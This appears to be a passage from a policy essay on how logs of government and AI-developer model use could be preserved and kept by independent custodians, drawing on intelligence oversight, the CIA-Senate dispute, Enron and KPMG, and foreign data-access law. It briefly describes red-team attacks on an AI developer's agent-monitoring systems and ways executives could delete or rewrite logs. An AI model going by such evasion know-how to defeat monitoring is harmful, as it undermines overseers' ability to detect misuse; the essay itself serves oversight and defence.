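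Inspectors general are better placed to find the log because they work inside the agency and can ask its engineers where it is. But the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating subjects such as operational plans and intelligence, and must then explain the decision to Congress within 30 days. The CIA director can likewise block an investigation to protect vital national security interests, and must give the intelligence committees reasons within seven days. Blocking an inquiry into the eleven nights would therefore alert Congress that there was something to look for.

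A president can also dismiss inspectors general. Donald Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

GAO, which struggled to get even unclassified records about DOGE, has weaker rights to logs of classified use. It can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In a 2011 directive, the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to cooperate with GAO in general, but usually to withhold material about core intelligence work, including analysis. An analyst's conversations with a model would probably count as such material.

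### The nearest thing to an AI log

The surveillance court's work already depends on something like an access log. The court supervises Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Goitein (2026) told the Senate in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* that Section 702 lets the government target foreigners abroad and obtain their communications without an individual court order. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the same database. Officials can search it for an American by name, but they must keep a record of each search term.

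Those records have exposed political misuse. Justice Department reviewers used them to find that an FBI analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search, according to a court opinion published in 2023.

The judges can order the government to change its procedures, but they can't make their findings public on their own. In March 2026 the court found major compliance problems with Section 702, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026). That September the administration missed a legal deadline to declassify one of the court's opinions (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). The court also has no general authority over government AI. It could ask about a model that searched intercepted messages,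 but the eleven nights involved no such messages.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could once have examined the subject more broadly. In 2023 it reported that agencies had not shown that warrantless searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as the Section 702 surveillance program as a whole. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican whose term was due to end a year later. The board needs three members for a quorum. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the board as "gutted" and unable to issue new critical oversight reports.

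### How the CIA searched the Senate's files

Even an overseer with a strong right to see records may have to read them on computers controlled by the agency it is investigating. The Senate intelligence committee had to do this when it investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The committee began in 2009, after learning that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The CIA wouldn't send its files to the Senate. Instead, it put more than six million pages on a special network in a building it had leased in Virginia, and gave the committee's staff a section of the network for their own work.

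Documents that the staff could already read then disappeared. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate in 2014 that the CIA had removed about 920 documents or pages on two occasions in 2010. By her account, CIA personnel first denied it, then blamed contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised for the removals in May 2010.

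The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review, now called the Panetta Review after the agency's director at the time. Feinstein said the drafts supported some of the committee's findings that the CIA officially disputed. Many of the drafts later disappeared from the network as well, but the staff had printed parts of the review and moved the printouts to a safe in a Senate office building.

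In January 2014 the CIA searched the committee's section of the network to find out how the staff had got the drafts. The agency's acting general counsel reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. When the dispute became public in March, CIA director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked into the Senate's computers.

The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, reached a different conclusion that July. He found that five CIA employees, two lawyers and three computer staff, had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so, and that the computer staff had shown a "lack of candor" in interviews. He also found that the criminal referral had no factual basis, because its author had relied on inaccurate information. CIA security officers had also run a keyword search of the Senate staff's emails on the network and read some of them, unaware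 that Brennan had ordered a halt. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders.

The CIA then convened an accountability board of three of its own officers and two outsiders, chaired by former senator Evan Bayh. In January 2015 the board recommended no discipline for the five. It found that they had acted reasonably in response to a possible security breach, and that the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed how to handle one.

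The board had a point about the agreement, because an agency has to investigate suspected leaks on its own classified network, and vague promises about privacy leave its staff guessing how far they can go. But any agency that supplies the network can find a security reason to look at what the people investigating it are reading. If the agency were hiding the eleven nights, it could search the investigators' files for "minister" and learn how close they were to finding out.

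The committee noticed that documents were missing only because its staff had already seen them. Recording a hash of every file on delivery would have revealed the other removals too, but recovering the files would have required a copy like the one in the Senate safe.

The committee's finished report was safer because several institutions held copies. The full text is more than 6,700 pages long and still classified, though the committee published a long summary in December 2014. The CIA inspector general's office later deleted its copy by mistake, and in 2017 the Trump administration began returning agencies' copies to the Senate. By then, one copy was in Barack Obama's presidential records, and a judge had ordered the government to deposit another with a federal court.

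### Overseers who search for themselves

Some countries let overseers use an agency's systems directly, so nobody at the agency has to select files for them. In the Netherlands, staff of the CTIVD, the committee that reviews the two intelligence services, can search the services' systems. Since 2024 the CTIVD has also been able to order the services to stop some cyber operations, though they can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Canada's review agency, NSIRA, has a similarly broad right to information, and agencies can withhold only cabinet confidences from it.

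Britain divides oversight between a judge and a group of parliamentarians. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, can demand documents from the intelligence agencies and access to their systems. The prime minister generally can't dismiss the commissioner unless both Houses of Parliament agree, but can cut sensitive passages from the commissioner's public reports. The commissioner mostly oversees surveillance powers such as interception and hacking. An inspector could check how an agency used a model to sort intercepted messages, but using a model to plan the takeover of a ministry might fall outside the commissioner's remit.

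The Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both Houses, has a wider remit but less access to information. A minister can veto the disclosure of sensitive information to it, and it mostly can't examine current operations. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government wouldn't let it question the officials it wanted to.

The Dutch arrangement looks like the best of these for AI logs. An overseer who can open the log at any time could find the first few nights of questions before the last night's are asked, without telling the agency what to look for. But the log would still be on the agency's machines, where administrators could see the overseer's searches or delete entries, so direct access works best alongside a copy kept somewhere else.

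### Proposals to log government AI use

Forethought's July 2026 post proposes that Congress require comprehensive logging of government AI use and designate the logs as federal records. This would largely solve the problem that zero data retention creates, since the agency would have to keep what the company discards. Officials can't lawfully destroy federal records, even classified ones, without the approval of the Archivist of the United States.

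The National Archives lets agencies delete many routine records of who signed in to a system once they have no further use for them. If AI logs fell under the same rule, an agency could decide it no longer needed the logs from the eleven nights and legally delete them. Congress would have to set a minimum retention period. It would also have to specify who may read the logs, because making them federal records doesn't settle that.

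Forethought would also like software to flag suspicious AI behaviour automatically to an oversight body, ideally something like the surveillance court or a congressional committee. An alert could then leave the agency before its head knew there was anything to suppress. Someone could switch the software off, but if it normally sent the overseer a message every day, even when it had found nothing, a missing message would be a warning.

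Forethought also proposes giving GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security and letting whistleblowers in secret work talk to Congress. More auditors won't help much if agencies can still turn them away. A whistleblower could at least tell a committee that a log exists and where to find it.

Overseers would also need AI to read what they received, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most* that Senate offices can use chatbots but not more advanced AI tools. Forethought suggests training, custom software and more technical experts for legislators and judges.

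Bills in Congress are more modest. On 17 September 2026, Representatives Addison McDowell, a Republican, and James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, introduced the FISA AI Reporting Act. It would direct the intelligence agencies to report to Congress on how they use AI, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 4402* (2026), which Adam Schiff introduced in April, would give the intelligence and judiciary committees, and the presiding judges of the surveillance court and its appeals court, a report on every AI system with access to raw FISA data. Raw data is data from which agencies have not yet removed protected details about Americans. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence would have to deliver the report within 120 days, covering each system's purpose, developer, training data and testing, and how people review its work. The committees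 and judges would also get notice and a legal assessment before any new system gained access.

A committee that knew which systems existed could ask much better questions about them. But the Senate bill doesn't require anyone to log individual uses, and it leaves out AI without access to FISA data. The officials who write the report may also do it badly. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards for disclosing their AI use.

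The Government Surveillance Reform Act comes closer to creating an access log. It would make agencies record their searches of Section 702 data and name the officer behind each automated search, according to a summary from Senator Lee's office. An agency could then no longer attribute a search to "the AI" alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Intelligence Accountability Act* (2026) would require the FBI to send its written statements about searches for Americans to a civil liberties officer every month. That officer works for the Director of National Intelligence, whom the president can fire, so the review would offer little protection against a president.

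Congress may soon have a chance to add such rules. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June after lawmakers from both parties blocked a temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). ARI notes that surveillance the court has already authorised can continue until March 2027. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that in November some Democrats wanted to help renew the programme through the annual defence bill, before the new Democratic majority could reform it. Forethought sees the annual defence and intelligence bills as promising because Congress has to pass them and members can add provisions fairly easily.

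### Secrecy and speed

Intelligence agencies can fairly object that every new reader of a log is another person who might leak it. A log of an analyst's questions could reveal an informant, or show an adversary what the United States doesn't know. Agencies also divide secrets into compartments so that one traitor can't take them all, and a single store of every agency's logs would undo that protection.

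This objection is mostly about reading the logs, so it is weaker against a rule that only requires preserving them. Each agency could send an encrypted copy of its logs to its own store on a classified network run by a court or Congress, and a judge could decide when anyone may open the copy. The intelligence committees already keep classified documents in secure rooms. A foreign spy might still steal both the copy and the key.

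Logging need not slow operations, because software can write an entry in a fraction of a second and nobody has to approve the query first. Delays come from rules that require permission, such as the warrant that the Government Surveillance Reform Act would require before officials read an American's messages. ARI points out that even this bill has an exception for an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Officers who use it would have 14 days to justify themselves to the surveillance court and Congress. Automatic flags could work the same way, allowing the operation to go ahead and requiring an explanation afterward.

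Forethought concedes that some of its rules might slow the government's adoption of AI, and takes this seriously because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. Logging is probably one of them, though storing and protecting years of classified conversations would cost money.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than delay. Military planners have legitimate reasons to ask which officials in a hostile government would resist and who would take over if a minister disappeared. Software that looked for coup planning would flag much of this work, and only someone with a clearance and some knowledge of the operation could tell it from a real plot. If overseers received hundreds of such alerts a week, they might stop reading them carefully.

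A president might also argue that the Constitution gives the White House control over classified information, so Congress can't force its disclosure. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said the president's authority over such information comes from the role of commander in chief, and administrations have cited the case ever since. But Congress has required reports on secret activities for decades, and presidents of both parties have mostly provided them.

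## Could an independent auditor keep them?

A private auditor could hold a copy of the log that neither a chief executive nor a president could delete by ordering a subordinate to do it. Accountants already examine companies' confidential books, and several organisations now do similar work on frontier models. But most of them visit the developer to read what they need and don't keep a copy. If someone deletes the log before the visit, or the day after, the auditor has at best a set of notes. An auditor who stores a copy can produce the question about the minister's signature months later, even if the original has been deleted.

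A visitor has to understand the models well enough to notice something odd, but a custodian mainly has to keep files safe and doesn't need to be able to read them.

### Auditors who visit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. It proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and that they examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An accurate audit of the public chatbot could still miss the research interface that exec-07 used. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, with rough costs.

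| Level | Length and cost | Records the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Limited documents about one system | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | Collusion among several parties, or sabotaged monitoring |
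| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs from across the company | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, which would be a mistake if its leaders were behind the eleven nights. The third and fourth levels would suit the case much better, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the third would be possible in early 2027 at best and the fourth in late 2027. The levels describe what an auditor may inspect, but none requires the auditor to keep a copy of the log. Each contract sets out how the auditor stores information.

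In October 2026, METR published an approach to risk assessment that lets it tell readers whether a company has redacted a report and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They may have broad access, but the evidence appears to stay on Anthropic's machines.

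A visiting auditor can still make a log more trustworthy. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October, another METR employee and someone from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR says the testers found new vulnerabilities both times. A similar test of the logging system might show that an executive could switch it off.

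A comment on the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* comes closest in this debate to proposing that an auditor keep the records. It suggests that developers install a small login tool that shows METR every change in who may use a model, with code names for people and models if necessary. If METR saved what the tool displayed, it would have an outside record of exec-07's standing exemption, but not of the questions that followed.

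A stored log is accurate only if the developer sends accurate entries, so an auditor may also need to test whether the entries are genuine. Goyal and colleagues simulated a simpler version of this problem, in which a developer sometimes passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Access to the model's internals helped most in detecting the swaps. The simulation used 1,500 small classifiers, far simpler than any frontier model, but an auditor with access to exec-07's model could at least rerun the logged questions and check whether the recorded answers were plausible.

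### The argument over redactions

In the autumn of 2026, evaluators and developers disagreed over how much of these reviews the public should see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using benchmark scores of unreleased models, internal measurements and interviews. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in the report, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

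The redactions covered important information. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, which METR read, Anthropic called it plausible that AI had more than doubled that speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

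METR complained that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. METR's Ajeya Cotra had already argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

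Cotra is right about scientific reviews, because the public has to judge their conclusions. Investigators need access logs to be kept, but seldom need them to be published. Developers would also more readily accept a custodian that published nothing. But the dispute shows that an auditor who only visits has little control over the evidence. METR could tell readers that evidence was missing, but if Anthropic later lost that evidence, readers could not use it to check METR's work. A custodian with its own copy could still give it to a court.

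### The stockbroker's third party

American stockbrokers have worked under something close to auditor custody. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires them to preserve certain records for set periods. In 1997, when the SEC first let them keep those records only in electronic form, it worried that a broker might be unable or unwilling to produce them. Brokers typically archived records on optical disks, which an examiner might not be able to read.

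So each such broker had to name a designated third party, usually a technology company, with the access and skill to download its records. The third party signed a letter to the regulators in advance, promising to take reasonable steps to produce any record that the broker failed to produce after reasonable notice.

A developer's auditor could sign the same letter. If the company stalled over the log of the eleven nights, investigators could go to someone who had already agreed to help and knew the system. But the broker's third party needed access to the records and didn't have to store them. If an executive had deleted the log or cancelled the third party's password, the third party could do little to help. Brokers also had to use write-once storage, which partly addressed this problem.

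Brokers came to dislike the arrangement. They had to pay a third party to hold standing access to their most sensitive records, and they argued that this created a security risk, since anyone who broke into the third party might also reach the broker's files. They also said their own staff understood modern systems better than any outsider could.

The SEC largely accepted this in October 2022. A broker may now name a senior executive in place of the third party. The executive must sign a similar promise and be able to produce the records, personally or through staff specialists. Brokers may also replace write-once storage with an audit trail that records who made each change or deletion and when, and that lets someone recreate the original.

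Those changes make sense for a brokerage, where the usual problem is a slow or disorganised firm and the SEC can punish it. In a suspected power grab, they would have exec-07 or one of exec-07's colleagues make the promise. When brokers keep records on a cloud company's servers, the SEC in some cases requires the cloud company to promise only that it will help regulators get the records, as far as it can, and won't obstruct them. A developer's auditor would have to promise much more.

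### Enron's accountants

An outside firm may want the evidence destroyed. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit work. Enron's chief accounting officer had once worked on the Enron account at Andersen. When an Andersen specialist objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from any role in the audit.

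In October 2001, with an SEC inquiry under way, an Andersen lawyer reminded colleagues of the firm's document retention policy, which called for discarding drafts and notes. From 23 October, staff shredded large quantities of paper about Enron and deleted computer files. They stopped after the SEC's subpoena arrived on 8 November. An instruction to follow the retention policy was enough to get evidence destroyed, without an order to destroy it.

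A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that August. In 2005, when little of the firm was left, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong or had a particular official proceeding in mind. The justices didn't say that the shredding was innocent.

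Congress had already responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't begun. SEC rules under the Act now require auditors to keep their working papers for seven years. The Act also moved the power to hire and pay a public company's auditor from its managers to a committee of independent directors, restricted the consulting work that auditors can sell to the same client, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work.

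### The leak to KPMG

The new inspectors could be compromised too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, was doing badly in the PCAOB's inspections, and in 2015 it hired one of the board's staff, Brian Sweet. He brought confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. A second PCAOB employee passed on more information before also joining KPMG, and a third, hoping for a job there, leaked later plans. KPMG staff went back over the papers for the audits due to be inspected and improved some of them. The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner reported it.

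KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, which also covered its staff's cheating on training exams. A jury convicted two of the people involved that year, but prosecutors dropped the case in 2023 after an appeals court narrowed the protection that fraud laws give to regulators' confidential information. A legislature that relied on auditors would therefore be wise to make leaking the auditors' plans a specific crime.

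An auditor's employee who wanted a job at the developer could do the same favour for exec-07 by warning that the auditors were about to sample executives' sessions from March. That would leave time to rewrite the log entries. If the developer had sent the auditor the log every night, the warning would be much less useful, because the rewritten entries would no longer match the auditor's copies.

In both scandals, the outsiders had something to gain from the people they were checking, so no bribe was needed. Andersen wanted to keep a large client that could complain about an inconvenient auditor, and the PCAOB's employees wanted better jobs. The same pressures exist in AI, but in different proportions. METR has accepted free use of developers' models but doesn't take payment from them for its reviews. It therefore has less to lose financially than Andersen did, but it can lose access.

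Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that some of those employees share. Gyges points out that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. That seems a fair criticism of METR as a custodian, since a firm that stored encrypted files would need hardly anyone who understands frontier models well. It is less convincing as a reason to keep METR out of Anthropic's offices, because few people have that understanding and many of them know each other.

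### One more way in for a thief

In April 2026, news outlets reported that outsiders had used a contractor's access to get into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An auditor would also need trusted access, which outsiders could misuse in the same way.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) map such risks for the defence think tank RUSI, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. Their seven categories include stolen credentials, accidental exposure and "access persistence", such as when a contractor's account keeps working after the job has ended. The safeguards they draw on include giving evaluators only the data they need, for a limited time.

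That advice is good for an auditor who only visits, but one who keeps the records can't follow it. The auditor holding the log of the eleven nights would have to keep everything for years, without knowing which entries would matter. It could make up for this by having no way to read the files and no account on the developer's systems.

Small organisations attract attackers too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and run up a large bill. In May others systematically probed its systems and tried, but failed, to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group reached sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

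METR also limits what its own people know. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally pass one company's secrets to another. It suggests temporary accounts that expire automatically and a record of every file an evaluator opens. An auditor that holds the access log should also keep such a record and send its hashes to someone else. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the auditor's staff had been reading the log.

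### A small organisation against a government

If the suspect were the head of government, the auditor might have to refuse an official demand, and it would have little basis in American law for doing so. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's analysis of a client's tax position, and the firm argued that such papers should be confidential, as a lawyer's would be. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, partly because an independent auditor has a duty to the public as well as to the client.

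Under the ruling, honest investigators could subpoena the log from the auditor without asking the developer, but so could a corrupt administration. A subpoena threatens the log's secrecy more than its survival, because the auditor can hand over a copy and keep its own. The greater danger to the log's survival is a raid in which agents take the disks.

A secrecy order would be harder to deal with, because the auditor couldn't warn anyone. In 2004, the FBI demanded a customer's records from Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, and ordered him never to mention the demand. He sued, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, and the FBI withdrew the demand in 2006. But Merrill couldn't tell the public who he was until 2010, and a court didn't lift the rest of the order until 2015. Such demands apply to communications companies and may not cover an auditor.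 Still, Merrill's case shows that a small organisation with free lawyers can refuse and win, though the public may not hear the whole story for a decade.

The government would have the most power over an auditor that kept logs of classified use. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered the security clearances of people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, suspended because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Krebs resigned a week later. An auditor whose staff had their clearances suspended could no longer read the logs. A president could also get rid of the auditor's copy by ending the company's own clearance to hold classified material, because the company would then have to return that material or dispose of it as the government directs.

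Political attacks might weaken a custodian even without a legal order. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. A president accused of plotting could cite such ties to dismiss an auditor's log as a partisan invention. Hashes of the log filed with a court before anyone was under suspicion would be better evidence against that charge than the auditor's word.

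A larger firm would have more lawyers, but it might also have more business to lose. Accenture, which Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, does a great deal of work for the federal government. METR has no comparable business. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, which would pay for a long court case if they didn't withdraw.

### What would make an auditor credible

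The money should come from a source that neither the developer nor the government can easily cut off. One model is the PCAOB, which is funded by a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers. Frontier developers could pay a similar fee into a common fund, which would pay the custodians under multi-year contracts. Brundage and colleagues propose a partial version of this, requiring that money for third-level audits come from a source other than the audited company.

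The developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a custodian quietly either. When an American public company changes its auditor, it has to announce the change within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the old auditor. The departing auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. A custodian's contract could go further and require the outgoing custodian to keep its copy of the records until a court or an oversight board approves the replacement.

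Rotation would stop a custodian from growing too friendly with one developer, but files can be lost during each handover. With three custodians serving six-year terms that end two years apart, two would always stay in place while the third handed over. The new custodian could compare its copy with theirs before the outgoing one deleted its own. Staff should also have to wait, perhaps a year or two, before moving between a custodian and a developer it served. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions.

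Using several custodians would also make the log much harder to destroy. Suppose three custodians each hold a copy, and each has a 10% chance of giving in to someone who wants the log gone. If they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. That estimate is too optimistic if one government can send the same order to all three, so at least one should have no clearances or federal contracts that officials could threaten to take away. But adding custodians makes a leak more likely, because a breach at any one of them can expose the log. If each has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A breach would matter much less if the custodians held only encrypted copies and the key were kept somewhere else.

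Finally, the law would have to protect a custodian that did its job. It could make it a crime to delete a deposited log without a judge's prior approval, which would remove Andersen's excuse that staff were only following a retention policy. It could also let a custodian under a secrecy order tell one designated judge about the order, and shield the custodian from lawsuits by the developer for answering a valid demand. Brundage and colleagues propose a limited safe harbour of this kind for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A president determined to stay in power might ignore all of these rules, but would still have to send agents to three separate offices to get the disks.

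## Can a foreign government compel the custodian to hand them over?

If one of those three offices were abroad, the president's agents couldn't simply raid it. But the custodian there would be subject to the host country's government as well, and the president might still be able to get its records without sending anyone.

A state can seize disks on its own territory. It can order a company incorporated or doing business there to produce records, even if they are stored elsewhere. It can also arrest the custodian's staff when they visit, or cut the company off from its customers and banks. Moving the records abroad protects them only from seizure, unless the custodian's legal home, staff and income are abroad too.

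### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In December 2013, US agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored only in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the law behind the warrant didn't cover data stored abroad. While the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress changed the law. The government got a new warrant, and the Court declared the case moot in April 2018 in *United States v. Microsoft Corporation*.

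Under the US *CLOUD Act* (2018), a provider must preserve and disclose customers' records in its "possession, custody, or control", even if they are stored abroad. American officials deny that this power was new. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) notes that more than 60 countries have joined a cybercrime convention that requires them to have a similar power, and lists Britain, France and Ireland among the states that claim it. Several governments could therefore compel disclosure of a log stored on an Irish server.

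A provider has 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand for the contents of communications on the grounds that complying would conflict with foreign law. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States. The disclosure must also create a real risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" country, which is one that has a data-sharing agreement in force with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. The judge weighs the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider might face abroad and the importance of the evidence. While the request is pending, the provider must preserve the data but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

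If exec-07 were an American, the custodian couldn't use this procedure. It could still make the older argument that courts should respect another country's law, but that argument has often failed. In the 1980s, a federal court fined the Bank of Nova Scotia about $1.8 million for its delay in producing records from its Caribbean branches, despite bank secrecy laws there. The court had jurisdiction over the bank because it had a branch in Miami.

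The CLOUD Act covers companies that offer communication or computing services, but it covers storage services only if they are offered to the public. An archive that worked only for AI developers might fall outside the Act, but an ordinary subpoena, like the one the bank received, could still reach it. The Justice Department acknowledges that American courts need jurisdiction over a company before they can compel it. A foreign custodian with no American office, staff or customers would be much harder to compel, but one that served American developers would have American customers.

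### The conflict with European law

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The entries from the eleven nights would count as personal data because exec-07 is an identifiable person.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that a company in the EU should generally refer a foreign authority to the company's own government unless an agreement allows direct requests. The company may sometimes disclose the data anyway, but it needs both a legal basis for the disclosure and a recognised ground for the transfer. The EDPB and EDPS (2019), the second of which is the privacy regulator for the EU's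 own institutions, concluded that without an agreement they could not establish that transfers under a CLOUD Act warrant were lawful, except in rare cases such as protecting someone's life.

A company subject to both US and EU law might have to choose between contempt of court and a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. A purely European custodian is in a better position because it can refuse a US order and cite EU law.

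But Article 48 doesn't apply if the foreign authority sends its demand to a parent company in its own country and the parent then asks its European subsidiary for the data. The subsidiary must still follow the GDPR's other rules on transfers, but if the parent's engineers can copy the files themselves, it may never get the chance to refuse. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that Microsoft France's chief lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that data from French public bodies would never go to the US government, though he said this had never happened. The European subsidiary of an American cloud company would therefore be a poor place to keep evidence against an American president.

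### Britain's notice to Apple

In January 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted iCloud backups available to the authorities. The order, called a technical capability notice, reportedly covered users worldwide. British law forbids companies from revealing such notices without permission, and the public learned of this one only when The Washington Post reported it in February.

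Apple then stopped offering British users its strongest backup encryption, for which it has no key. It also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the judges refused in April. In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. By October, news outlets were reporting a second notice, this time limited to British users.

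A custodian in London could receive a similar order and be unable to warn the developer or American investigators. It would have far less money than Apple for a legal fight, and perhaps no foreign government willing to intervene. Its best protection would be to accept only files that the developer had already encrypted. A notice can require a company to remove encryption applied by the company or on its behalf, but this wouldn't cover the developer's encryption.

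### How far does China's intelligence law reach?

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. American officials often cite these articles as proof that any Chinese company must hand over whatever the agencies want.

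Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, disputed this in 2018 by submitting an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to American regulators. The lawyers argued that the law doesn't let agencies order a manufacturer to plant spyware in its equipment, and that it doesn't apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. They also pointed to Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights.

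Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the real question is what a company could do if officials ignored those limits. Jeremy Daum of Yale, who translates Chinese legislation, thinks critics exaggerate what Article 7 requires. But he also thinks its wording matters little because the state has many other ways to apply pressure.

Clarke and Daum seem right about what matters for a custodian. Apple could take the British government to a tribunal, and Nicholas Merrill could take the FBI to court. No Chinese company is publicly known to have brought a similar challenge against its country's intelligence services. A developer choosing a custodian abroad should therefore read the law and also check whether companies there have ever refused such a demand and won.

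### How SWIFT moved its records

Banking offers the fullest precedent for moving sensitive records out of a government's reach. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. Until the end of 2009, it stored every message for 124 days at data centres in both the Netherlands and Virginia, so that one could take over if the other failed.

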